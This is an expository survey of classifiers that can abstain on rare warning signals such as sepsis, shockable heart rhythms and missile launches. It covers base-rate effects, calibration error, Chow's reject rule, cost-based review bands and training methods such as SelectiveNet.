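# Calibrated abstention in classifiers for rare, noisy and shifting warning signals

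## What does it mean for a classifier to withhold judgement?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories. Some classifiers look for one rare and serious thing, such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in a patient's measurements, a gun in a school camera's picture, or a missile launch in satellite data. Such a classifier must normally output either "alarm" or "no alarm" for every input, however poor the evidence. A classifier with a reject option has a third output, meaning "I don't know". Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the idea to 1970. The usual purpose of a reject option is to let the machine handle the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones to a human expert.

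### From a score to an alarm

The event is the rare thing the classifier is meant to detect. Cases that contain it are positives, and all others are negatives. A learning algorithm trains the classifier by fitting it to past cases with recorded outcomes, called labels. Given a new case, such as a patient's temperature, heart rate and blood results, the trained classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the case contains the event.

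The score raises an alarm only if it is above a threshold that somebody has chosen. In *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) give the example of a scan that scores 0.6, which is positive under a threshold of 0.5 and negative under one of 0.7. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed events. Sensitivity is the share of events that raise an alarm, and specificity is the share of non-events that do not.

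Suppose that a hospital's classifier checks 100,000 cases, of which 100 are sepsis. The base rate, the share of all cases that are events, is then 0.1%. Suppose also that sensitivity is 80% and specificity 95%, which sounds respectable. The classifier raises an alarm for 80 of the 100 events and misses 20. It also raises an alarm for 5% of the 99,900 negatives, which makes 4,995 false alarms. Only 80 of the 5,075 alarms are real. The positive predictive value, meaning the share of alarms that are real events, is about 1.6%. In general,

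positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) / [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

and when the base rate is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for software that watches computer logs for break-ins. His imagined site produces a million log records a day, of which about 20 are traces of an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every trace would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000 the share drops to about 2%, and Axelsson expected that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off.

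Better sensitivity barely raises the positive predictive value. In the hospital example, perfect sensitivity would lift it from 1.6% to 2.0%. For half of the alarms to be real at the present sensitivity, specificity would have to reach 99.92%.

Products on the market can also produce mostly false alarms when the condition they detect is rare. Klontzas and colleagues describe an approved tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs, with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%. Where 3% of patients have such a clot, 63% of the tool's alarms are false. Studies submitted for regulatory approval commonly contain about 50% positives, and at that rate about 95% of the tool's alarms would be correct. For intensive-care patients, *Machine Learning Model for Sepsis Prediction in Prolonged and Chronic Critical Illness* reports that at best about 21 alerts in 100 were correct. The problem is worse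 for rare diseases. Most of the algorithms in *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding* had a specificity above 99.995%, yet the highest positive predictive value was about 11%, for the genetic disorder Williams syndrome.

Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The hospital's classifier is right in 95% of cases, while a program that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.9% but would be useless. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical laboratories, therefore recommends that developers report false-alert rates and how much manual checking the alerts require.

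### The third answer

A third answer uses two thresholds. *Split the Labor* (2026) describes a system that asserts when the score is above the upper threshold, rejects when it is below the lower one, and abstains when it falls between them, in the review band. An abstention that sends the case to a person is a referral. Where the thresholds should lie depends on the loss from a miss, a false alarm and a review, which is the subject of Chow's 1970 rule.

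Now give the hospital's classifier a review band around its old threshold, and suppose that 5,000 cases fall into it, 30 of them events.

| | Events | Non-events |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold: alarm | 80 | 4,995 |
| One threshold: no alarm | 20 | 94,905 |
| Review band: alarm | 60 | 2,015 |
| Review band: abstention | 30 | 4,970 |
| Review band: no alarm | 10 | 92,915 |

Coverage is the share of cases on which the classifier does give an answer, here 95%. Selective risk is the error rate among the cases it answers. In the notation of Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, a function g(x) equals 1 when the classifier answers case x and 0 when it abstains. Coverage is the average of g, and

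selective risk = average of (loss × g) / coverage

where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With one threshold the hospital's classifier made 5,015 errors in 100,000 cases, or 5.0%. With the band it makes 2,025 errors in 95,000, or 2.1%.

Any classifier can lower its selective risk by answering fewer of the hard cases, so that apparently large gain has to be read together with coverage. Lim, Hicks and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel*. Their classifier is for automated external defibrillators, the devices in schools and workplaces that decide whether a patient's heart needs an electric shock. To compare their way of abstaining with four others, they made every method abstain on exactly the same number of heart recordings. In their main test, 2.8% of the answers were then wrong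 under their method and 2.9% under its closest rival, a much smaller difference than unequal coverage can produce.

Another weakness of selective risk for warning systems is that it counts a missed event and a false alarm equally. Of the 2,025 errors that remain in the hospital example, 2,015 are false alarms and 10 are missed events, so doubling the missed events would barely change the selective risk.

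### Whether a score of 10% means 10%

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that one in ten of the cases it scores at 10% is an event. Calibration makes thresholds easier to set sensibly, but an accurate classifier can still be poorly calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that a large image classifier of the time was more accurate than an older, smaller one but much too confident. Later designs have often done better, according to Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, so calibration needs checking for each system.

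For a rare event, calibrated scores are mostly very small. In the hospital example, the original 5,075 alarms would have an average score of 0.016, and the cases in the review band would average 0.006. The review band is therefore far below 0.5, the score a reader might associate with uncertainty.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, an evaluator sorts N test cases into bins by score. For each bin k, let nₖ be the number of cases, sₖ their average score and fₖ the share of them that are events. Then

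ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |fₖ − sₖ|

which is the average gap between score and frequency, with each bin weighted by its size. The weighting makes the result more stable, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains, since a bin with a handful of cases cannot dominate it. For rare events this is also the trouble. Suppose the classifier gave its 5,075 alarms an average score of 0.10, about six times too high, and scored the remaining 94,925 cases correctly. With one bin for each group, the gap of 0.084 among the alarms has a weight of only 5%, and the ECE is about 0.004. That looks excellent.

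Lane also notes that when most probabilities are tiny, the ECE stays small even if the scores are wrong by a factor of ten. An alternative is the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which would be 0.084 here. Lane thinks it may suit safety-critical uses best, but in small test sets it depends heavily on where the evaluator sets the bin boundaries. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that bins can also hide errors, because scores that are too high and scores that are too low cancel out within a bin.

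Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can be useless for sorting cases. A program that gave all 100,000 cases a score of 0.001 would have an ECE of zero, because one case in a thousand is an event, but it could not tell a septic patient from a healthy one. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) makes the same point about any forecast that always repeats the base rate.

### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

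If the hospital's classifier gives a patient a score of 0.0001, it confidently classifies that patient as negative, whereas abstaining would mean making no judgement either way. Some systems don't distinguish the two. The classifier in *Split the Labor* emits no label when the evidence for that label falls below a single threshold, so a missing label may mean either that the evidence pointed the other way or that there was too little evidence to decide.

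A classifier may abstain for two different reasons. The first, which Hendrickx and colleagues call ambiguity rejection, is that a familiar kind of case could belong to either class. For example, a patient has a fever and a fast pulse the day after surgery, and some past patients with the same readings had sepsis while others were recovering normally. More training data of the same sort will not separate the two groups, but adding a relevant measurement that the classifier lacks might. Ambiguity can also arise because the model is too simple for the pattern in the data, such as when it uses a straight line where the true boundary is curved.

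Novelty rejection means abstaining because a case is unlike the training data. For example, a classifier trained on data from adults may receive a child's readings, or a broken sensor may send values that no patient could have. Hendrickx and colleagues also include inputs deliberately built to mislead the classifier, and gradual change in the cases themselves.

A review band mainly catches ambiguous cases. An unfamiliar input can receive any score, including one close to 0 or 1. Lane cites research attributing overconfident predictions far from the training data to a common component of neural networks. The classifier may therefore return a confident "no alarm" for the broken sensor's readings. To catch such errors, the system needs a separate check on how closely the input resembles the training data.

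### Rare, noisy and shifting

These words describe what makes abstention hard to get right in warning systems, and the defibrillator study has an example of each.

When a warning signal is rare, a classifier has few positive cases to learn from. Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction*, class anything up to 1% of cases as extremely rare, and the hospital example is ten times rarer than that limit. The shortage affects testing as much as training. The American Heart Association's standard for defibrillators calls for at least 200 episodes of coarse ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that needs a shock, and at least 100 of asystole, a flat line that does not. Lim and colleagues had 41 patients with coarse ventricular fibrillation and nine with asystole, and declined to judge whether their classifier met the standard for either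 rhythm.

"Noisy" covers both label noise, meaning wrong answers in the training data, and unreliable inputs. Lim and colleagues used public databases in which the meaning of one code varied. In one database it stood for a normal heartbeat, but in several others it was a catch-all that could also cover the rhythm of a dying heart or a lost signal. When they checked the amplitude of 92 recordings labelled asystole, they kept 45. The inputs were also noisy, because chest compressions produce electrical interference at much the same frequencies as ventricular fibrillation.

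"Shifting" refers to distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. Lim and colleagues trained on public research recordings and tested on records from a defibrillator manufacturer. Of the 392 test patients who needed no shock, 113 had a rhythm in a category absent from the training data.

### What happens to the case nobody has answered

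When a classifier abstains on a patient, the patient will still be either treated or not treated. Every abstention therefore needs a default, which is what happens if nobody does anything further. Under referral, a person takes the case, which uses some of that person's time. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026), for instance, assumes a cost of 1 for sending a doubtful support request to a human sorter and 5 for sending a request to the wrong team. Under silent abstention, nobody reviews the case and the default takes effect.

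In the hospital example, a faultless reviewer who examined all 5,000 cases in the band would find the 30 events there. Adding the 60 that raised an alarm, the hospital would catch 90 of the 100 events. If nobody examines the band, those 30 events are missed, and total misses rise to 40, twice as many as before the classifier could abstain. Selective risk is 2.1% either way. The hospital could instead treat every abstention as an alarm, which would also catch 90 events but raise 6,985 false alarms in total. Users of a sepsis model that reports "indeterminate" face the same choice.

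There may be no expert at hand when a defibrillator is used, and the device either delivers a shock or does not. Lim and colleagues therefore count "indeterminate" as "no shock", which makes it an error whenever the patient needed a shock. Their classifier returned "indeterminate" for 1.1% to 1.5% of recordings at the interference levels where it met the parts of the standard they could test. They contrast this with two commercial algorithms, cprINSIGHT and AWC. cprINSIGHT gives no decision in about 30% of analyses, and its published performance covers only the rest. When AWC detects signs of a shockable rhythm, it pauses chest compressions to analyse a cleaner signal, which happens in 27.7% of analyses. The pause provides better evidence, but longer pauses before a shock are associated with lower survival.

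## When should a classifier abstain?

A classifier should abstain on a case when abstaining has a lower expected loss than either of its two answers. C. K. Chow, a researcher at IBM, worked out the rule for machines that read printed characters. These machines could reject a letter they could not identify, which then went through a second scan or to a person.

### Chow's rule

In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, Chow (1970) assigned a penalty of 1 to an error, 0 to a correct answer and t, between 0 and 1, to an abstention. If the most likely class has probability m, answering carries an average penalty of 1 − m, so the classifier should abstain whenever 1 − m is greater than t. With a t of 0.2, a classifier that watches for one event should raise an alarm when the event's probability is above 80%, raise no alarm when it is below 20% and abstain in between. If t is above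 0.5, this classifier never abstains, because the more likely of two classes always has a probability of at least 50%.

The value of t also fixes the exchange rate between abstentions and errors. At t = 0.2, widening the band slightly removes one error for every five extra abstentions, and the classifier would have answered the other four cases correctly. Chow used this to calculate the error rate from the abstentions alone. If A(u) is the share of cases on which the classifier abstains at threshold u, its error rate at threshold t is

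E(t) = −∫₀ᵗ u dA(u)

and nobody has to check a single answer. That would be welcome where confirmed events are scarce, but the formula holds only if the probabilities are right. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and separate thresholds for each class do better.

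### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Chow's rule gives all errors the same weight, which does not suit the hospital's sepsis classifier. The classifier's 5,075 alarms had an average sepsis probability of 1.6%. With t at 0.2, nearly every patient would fall below the abstention band and get "no alarm".

Suppose instead that a miss costs M, a false alarm F and a review R, while correct answers cost nothing. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. For a patient with event probability p, the expected costs are as follows.

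| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| No alarm | pM |
| Alarm | (1 − p)F |
| Referral | R |

Referral is cheaper than "no alarm" when R < pM, which means p > R/M. It is cheaper than an alarm when R < (1 − p)F, which means p < 1 − R/F. The review band is therefore

R/M < p < 1 − R/F

and it exists only if R/M + R/F is below 1. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, writes the same condition as R < MF/(M + F). A classifier that cannot refer should start to raise alarms where pM = (1 − p)F, at p = F/(M + F), and any review band contains that point.

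If a false alarm costs 20 times as much as a review and a miss costs 1,000 times as much, the classifier should send cases to reviewers when the predicted probability is between 0.1% and 95%. Without reviewers, it should raise an alarm from 1.96% upward. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the hospital's 100,000 cases would have the following costs, measured in reviews.

| Policy | Missed events | False alarms | Reviews | Total cost |
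|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alarm | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Review every case | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| The original single threshold | 20 | 4,995 | 0 | 119,900 |
| Refer the 5,000 cases in the band | 10 | 2,015 | 5,000 | 55,300 |
| Refer those and all 2,075 alarms | 10 | 0 | 7,075 | 17,075 |

The original threshold does worse than switching the classifier off, because alarms with an average probability of 1.6% are not worth raising at these prices. Once the cases in the review band go to a reviewer, sending the 2,075 alarms to the reviewer too cuts the remaining cost by more than two thirds. Only 60 of those alarms (2.9%) are real, so they all belong in the review band unless a few scored above 95%. When an event is rare and review is cheap, the classifier should hardly ever raise an alarm on its own.

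Reviewing everybody costs the same as reviewing nobody because the lower edge of the band, 0.1%, equals the hospital's base rate. A patient about whom the classifier has no information is exactly on that edge. Whether to refer a patient therefore depends on whether the true probability is nearer 0.05% or 0.2%, so the scores have to be calibrated in that region. They can be quite wrong elsewhere because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the rule depends only on which side of a threshold a case lies. For example, patients scored at 5% and 50% both go to a reviewer.

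Errors near the referral threshold add little loss per patient, but they can overwhelm the reviewers. Suppose 50,000 patients each have a true probability of 0.08% and the classifier scores them all at 0.16%. It refers them all, for a loss of 50,000, when leaving them alone would have led to an expected loss of 40,000 from misses. The difference is moderate, but the reviewers have 50,000 extra cases.

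Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, encountered the calibration problem with a much more common event. Their classifier predicts days on which the Columbia River is too warm for salmon, and 55% of the test days were too warm. They assigned a loss of 100 to a miss, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review, so the lower edge was 1%. They trained a second model to estimate the chance that the classifier was wrong. It ranked the errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did, but using it to decide which days to refer gave an average loss of 0.567 per day, compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule. The second model was trained on 1,195 days, and they think a longer record is needed to estimate probabilities near 1% accurately. At the hospital's edge of 0.1%, 1,195 cases would contain about one event.

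Sometimes there is no band of scores in which abstaining is worthwhile. *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) tested a diabetes classifier under seven sets of penalties, and in four of them abstaining was never worthwhile. Tortorella gave each correct answer a benefit that is lost when the classifier abstains, and in those four settings the penalties for errors were small compared with that benefit. In the setting with the largest penalties for errors, the classifier abstained on 70% of the diabetics and 57% of the healthy women.

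A review can also cost more for an event than for a non-event, since a septic patient's treatment may have to wait for the reviewer. Hu's general formulas allow for this. If the wait adds 100 to the cost of reviewing a septic patient, the lower edge rises only from 0.10% to 0.11%, but the upper edge falls from 95% to 16%. The classifier should then raise more alarms directly, but still refer almost as many low-scoring patients.

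### Reviewers who make mistakes

Suppose now that reviewers miss 20% of the events among their cases and wrongly confirm 1% of the non-events. A referral then costs

R + 0.2pM + 0.01(1 − p)F

For this to be less than pM, the cost of "no alarm", p has to satisfy

p > (R + 0.01F) / (0.8M + 0.01F) = 1.2 / 800.2 ≈ 0.15%

and for it to be less than (1 − p)F, the cost of an alarm,

p < (0.99F − R) / (0.99F + 0.2M) = 18.8 / 219.8 ≈ 8.6%

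The lower edge of the abstention range rises by half, mainly because reviewers now find only 80% of events. The upper edge drops from 95% to 8.6% because a reviewer may dismiss a real event that an alarm would have caught. For a patient with a 50% chance of sepsis, the average loss is 10 for an alarm and 101 for a referral.

Doctors have used this reasoning for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived one probability above which a doctor should order a test and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without testing. The formulas above come from *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025), with a human reviewer in place of the test. Böttcher and Felder trace part of the arithmetic to Peirce, who in 1884 valued tornado forecasts by the profit from a correct warning and the loss from a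 false one.

When events are rare, comparing the reviewer's accuracy with the classifier's is a poor way to decide whether to refer cases. Yu and colleagues prove that referral raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the classifier on the referred cases, and in their simulation the break-even point was about 93%. But of the 5,000 cases in the hospital's band, only 0.6% are events, so answering "no alarm" to all of them is 99.4% accurate, while the fallible reviewers would be 98.9% accurate. Referral still has the lower expected loss, about 2.4 per case compared with 6 for "no alarm", because the reviewers catch most of the events.

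An abstention rule also has to compare a review with the better of the two automatic answers. In the river study, the rule compared a review only with the answer the classifier gave at a threshold of 50%. With simulated reviewers who were right 70% of the time, its lowest cost was 1.563 per day. A single threshold chosen to suit the costs, with no reviewers, cost 0.596 per day.

All of this assumes that reviewers are equally reliable on every case, but the cases a classifier handles poorly may be hard for people too.

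### A price or a cap

A hospital may prefer not to set a penalty for each review. It can instead limit abstentions by setting a minimum coverage and minimizing selective risk, or limit errors by setting a maximum selective risk and maximizing coverage. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) proves that the optimal strategies for all three versions of the problem share one form. It credits the two versions with limits to Pietraszek (2005). For each case, the classifier calculates the expected loss of its better answer. It answers if that loss is below a threshold, abstains if it is above, and may have to choose at random if the two are equal.

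The three approaches differ only in how they set the risk threshold. With a fixed penalty for abstaining, the threshold equals that penalty. With a cap on abstentions, it is set so that the permitted share of cases lies above it. With a cap on errors, it can be higher than the cap, because the cap applies to the average and many safe answers can offset a risky one.

Choosing at random which cases to abstain on matters when many are equally doubtful. In one of Chow's examples, three eighths of all cases each have a one-in-three chance of error and the rest are certain. If the user lets the classifier abstain on only 20% of all cases, it has to pick about half of the doubtful ones at random. Ties of that size are unusual when scores vary continuously.

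The shared form lets a hospital set whichever quantity it finds easiest to state. But the caps replace only R, and the expected cost of an answer still depends on M and F. If the hospital counts all errors equally, a cap on errors does not help detect a rare event, because a program that never raises an alarm is wrong in only 0.1% of cases and meets a cap of 1% without a single referral. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) caps the share of events and the share of non-events on which the classifier may abstain, instead of assigning costs to errors. A hospital could also cap the errors in each class separately, if it has enough recorded events to set the caps.

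### Reviewers' hours as a price

A limit on reviewers' hours works like a higher R. Yu and colleagues show that if the reviewers can take only k cases, the hospital should refer the k cases with the largest expected saving, so each extra review saves less than the one before. If the reviewers are reliable, the ordinary rule selects the same k cases when R is raised until the band holds k cases.

| Effective price of a review | Review band (M = 1,000, F = 20) |
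|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% to 95% |
| 5 | 0.5% to 75% |
| 10 | 1% to 50% |
| 15 | 1.5% to 25% |
| 19.6 | closes at 1.96% |

When reviewers have fewer hours, the band of scores referred to them narrows towards 1.96%, where raising an alarm and not raising one have the same expected loss. Referring the scores nearest to 50% instead would use reviewers' time on the wrong patients.

Whether a classifier should abstain also depends on how busy the experts are at that moment. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) analyses a language model that can pass questions to a queue of experts. The optimal policy refers a question when the expected cost of an error exceeds the "marginal cost of deferral", which is the expert's fee plus the extra waiting that one more case will cause. When the queue is full, the model cannot refer the question. In the paper's experiments, taking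 the queue into account made no difference when experts cleared each question before the next arrived, but it made a large difference when they fell behind. Under such a policy, a hospital's classifier might refer a patient on a quiet night but report "no alarm" for the same patient on a busy one.

Reviewers may tighten the rule themselves by checking fewer cases when they are busy. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that people checking AI output under congestion will rationally let more of it through unchecked. In the model, waiting time grows with ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of reviewers' capacity in use. That factor is 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%. An outbreak of infection would therefore lengthen the wait for a review just as more patients needed one.

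### Putting a number on a catastrophe

One objection is that nobody can say how many reviews are worth doing to avoid missing one missile launch. Franc and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem, that errors and abstentions may be measured in different units.

People can sometimes settle on a ratio by discussion. Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, had seven groups of postgraduate students, most of them doctors, list the harms of acting wrongly and of wrongly failing to act. Each student then divided 100 points among the harms. The share given to wrongful action is the threshold for acting, F/(M + F) in the notation used here. For drug-resistant tuberculosis, the groups set the threshold at about 50%, but when students judged descriptions of individual patients, their threshold was about 36%. Two groups discussing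 a change of HIV treatment reached 24% and 46%. Disagreement on that scale is manageable for an ordinary treatment decision. The method is unsuitable for a catastrophe that calls for a ratio above 99 to 1, because nobody can express such a ratio in whole points out of 100.

When Yu and colleagues raised M, the penalty for a miss, from the equivalent of 1 review to 500, the share of days referred rose from 1.7% to 44% and then levelled off, so past a certain value the exact penalty no longer mattered. For a rare event, the exact value still matters if the penalty for a false alarm, F, stays low. With M at 1,000,000, F still at 20 and the fallible reviewers described above, alarms should start at a probability of about 0.009%. This is below the base rate, so the hospital would have to raise an alarm even for a patient it knew nothing about.

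For a missile warning, though, a false alarm could be as disastrous as a miss. If M and F are both 1,000,000, a perfect reviewer should see every warning with a probability of being real between 0.0001% and 99.9999%. With the fallible reviewers, the band narrows to between 1.2% and 83%, because a 1% chance of wrongly confirming an attack is a grave risk. The time a review takes barely affects this narrower band, which depends almost entirely on the ratio of M to F and the reviewers' error rates, so nobody needs to express a catastrophe in hours of work.

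M matters even less when the number of reviews is fixed. Among patients who would otherwise get "no alarm", a perfect review reduces the expected loss by pM − R, so patients with higher p should be reviewed first whatever the value of M. M still affects the probability at which alarms should begin and how many reviewers to employ. A hospital that hires just enough reviewers to check every patient above 0.5% is implicitly treating a miss as being as bad as 200 reviews.

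## How does a classifier learn to abstain?

The cost rules require a probability for each case, and a classifier has to learn that probability, or a substitute for it, from past cases. The simplest methods take a classifier trained in the ordinary way and withhold its least confident answers. Other methods make abstention part of the training.

### Using the classifier's own confidence

A neural network that sorts cases into K classes first computes one number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

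pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

A classifier's confidence is the highest probability it assigns to any class. The classifier answers if its confidence is above a threshold and abstains otherwise. For 90% coverage, an engineer ranks held-out cases by confidence and sets the threshold so that 10% fall below it.

The threshold has to be set on held-out cases because a network is usually more confident about its training data. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) showed this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. A threshold set on the training images for 75% coverage gave only 64% on new images. Setting the threshold for a target coverage doesn't require labels, which helps when confirmed events are scarce. By the bound used in the paper, about 18,400 held-out cases bring coverage within one percentage point of the target with 95% certainty.

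With two classes, confidence is the larger of s and 1 − s, where s is the event score. Almost all of the hospital's patients score far below 50%, so the classifier is least confident about the patients who are most likely to have sepsis. A threshold on confidence therefore makes it abstain on the highest-scoring patients and answer "no alarm" for the rest. This is close to the best policy in the cost calculations if reviewers see the abstentions, but if nobody sees them, the classifier hardly ever raises an alarm.

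### Asking several networks

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often five, that start from different random values and learn from the same data. Their errors differ, so the average of their probabilities is usually a better guide than any single network's. The amount of disagreement between them is also useful. Suppose five networks all give one patient a score of 10%, while for another patient four networks give 1% and the fifth gives 46%. Both averages are 10%, but the first patient looks like a familiar borderline case, while the disagreement over the second suggests that the training data were not enough to determine that patient's risk.

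An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. It runs that network many times with some units randomly switched off and measures how much the output varies. Geifman and El-Yaniv ran their network 100 times per image and got slightly worse results than when they used the highest class probability from a single run.

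### Training a network to select its cases

SelectiveNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv's own method, is a network with three outputs, or heads, that share the same earlier layers. The prediction head f classifies the case. The selection head g returns a number between 0 and 1, and the network answers only if that number is above a threshold. An auxiliary head h also classifies every case, but only during training. For a target coverage c, training minimizes

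L = α [ r(f, g) + λ · max(0, c − φ(g))² ] + (1 − α) r(h)

Here r(f, g) is the selective risk on the training data, φ(g) is the coverage and r(h) is the auxiliary head's average loss over all cases. The squared term penalizes the network for answering fewer cases than the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv set λ to 32 and α to 0.5. Without the auxiliary head, the network would focus on a fraction c of the training cases before it had learned useful features, and might settle on the wrong cases.

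Geifman and El-Yaniv compare this to an exam in which students answer five out of ten questions. A student who studies only the five easiest topics may do better than one who studies all of them. On CIFAR-10, the shares of wrong answers were as follows.

| Coverage | Highest class probability | Monte Carlo dropout | SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.79% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.43% |
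| 80% | 1.05% | 1.08% | 0.86% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.43% | 0.32% |

Most of the reduction comes from abstaining at all, and the trained selection head adds a smaller further reduction. That head also requires a new network for each target coverage.

### An extra "abstain" class

Another approach gives the network one more output class, meaning "abstain", and a loss that makes this class worth choosing for doubtful cases. The method called Deep Gamblers, from 2019, treats the outputs as bets. The network divides a stake of 1 among the classes and a reserve. A bet on the right class pays o times the stake, a bet on a wrong class pays nothing, and the reserve keeps its value. The loss is

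−log(o · p_y + p₀)

where p_y is the bet on the correct class and p₀ the reserve. The best policy keeps the whole stake in reserve whenever the most likely class has a probability of 1/o or less. With o at 1.25 that limit is 80%, the same as under Chow's rule with t at 0.2. Like Chow's rule, the method treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

Self-adaptive training, from 2020, uses an abstain class differently. After some ordinary training, it gradually replaces each recorded label with a mixture of the label and the network's own past predictions. If the predictions keep differing from the label, the loss shifts weight to "abstain". This is useful when the label is wrong, but the same shift would occur for a real event that the network keeps missing.

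It is doubtful whether the special outputs themselves select well. *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2023) found that networks with a selection head or an abstain class did better mainly because the extra training made them better classifiers. Ignoring the special output and thresholding the same networks' ordinary class scores gave even better results.

### Abstaining when the score is unreliable

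All of these methods abstain where an error is likely. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) argues that this can withhold the most useful information. It gives the example of a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" would be wrong three times in ten, so an ordinary selective classifier may abstain. But a doctor who knew the risk was 30% might change the patient's care. The paper's classifier would report the 30% risk, abstaining only if that figure were untrustworthy.

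With s for the score, y for the outcome (1 for an event, 0 otherwise) and g for the decision to report the score, the requirement is

average of y, given s = a and g = 1, equals a

for every score a that the system still reports. Suppose that a faulty analyser in one ward makes every patient's risk five percentage points higher than the score, while the scores in other wards are correct. A selector that rejects every patient from that ward leaves the remaining scores calibrated, including those near 50%. A selector based on confidence would keep low scores from the faulty ward and reject correct scores near 50% from the others.

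Fisch and colleagues leave the original classifier unchanged and train a small second network as the selector. It receives the classifier's output and four measures of how unusual the case is compared with the training data. Training minimizes

[ (λ₁/N²) Σᵢⱼ (yᵢ − sᵢ)² (yⱼ − sⱼ)² gᵢ gⱼ k(sᵢ, sⱼ) ]^½ − (λ₂/N) Σᵢ log gᵢ

where gᵢ is between 0 and 1 during training and k is larger for cases with similar scores. The first term penalizes accepting pairs of cases that have similar scores and large errors. The second stops the selector from rejecting everything. To prepare it for changed conditions, they repeatedly distort the training data and can concentrate on the versions where calibration is worst. For lung scans, they drew patients from the 33 hospitals in the data in varying proportions. A final threshold, set on unlabelled cases, fixes the coverage.

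This loss only approximates the goal. Even a perfectly calibrated score of 50% has an average squared error of 0.25, while a calibrated score of 1% has an error of about 0.01, so training still somewhat favors confident cases.

The lung-cancer selector was trained on 6,282 scans and tested on 1,337 from a different hospital. Across the lung scans and two sets of distorted photographs, the method reduced calibration error by 18% to 25% compared with common alternatives such as selection by confidence. The lung results varied most because there was less data. The method depends on someone devising distortions that resemble future changes in the classifier's inputs.

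On the lung scans, selection by confidence kept mainly patients with a very low predicted risk and rejected a disproportionate number of those who later developed cancer. The calibrated selector did this less. Fisch and colleagues consider the disproportionate rejection a fault because their system is meant to tell radiologists about risk, but it would be an advantage if every rejected scan went to a radiologist anyway. A hospital could combine the approaches by referring every patient whose score is unreliable and applying the cost rule to the others.

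### How far selectors fall short of perfect

A perfect selector would withhold every wrong answer before it withheld a right one. If the classifier is right in a share a of all cases, the accuracy of its answers at coverage c would then be 1 when c is at most a, and a/c when c is larger. Rabanser and Papernot analysed the gap between this ideal and the accuracy of real selectors in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (October 2025).

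The hospital's single-threshold classifier made 5,015 errors. A perfect selector with 5,000 abstentions would use them all on errors, leaving 15. The review band left 2,025, so its accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 99.98% for the perfect selector, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Rabanser and Papernot prove that, with high probability, the measured gap is at most the sum of five terms.

| Source | What it means | What can reduce it |
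|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | Cases that look the same have different outcomes | Repeated or corrected labels, where wrong labels cause the noise |
| Approximation error | The classifier is too simple for the true pattern | A larger network, or more general training beforehand |
| Ranking error | Some wrong answers have higher confidence than right ones | An ensemble, or a trained predictor of errors |
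| Statistical noise | The number of test cases is limited | More test cases |
| Optimization error and distribution shift | Training misses the best fit, or new cases differ from the training data | Better training, or adaptation to the new data |

The terms overlap, since a larger network often ranks its answers better as well.

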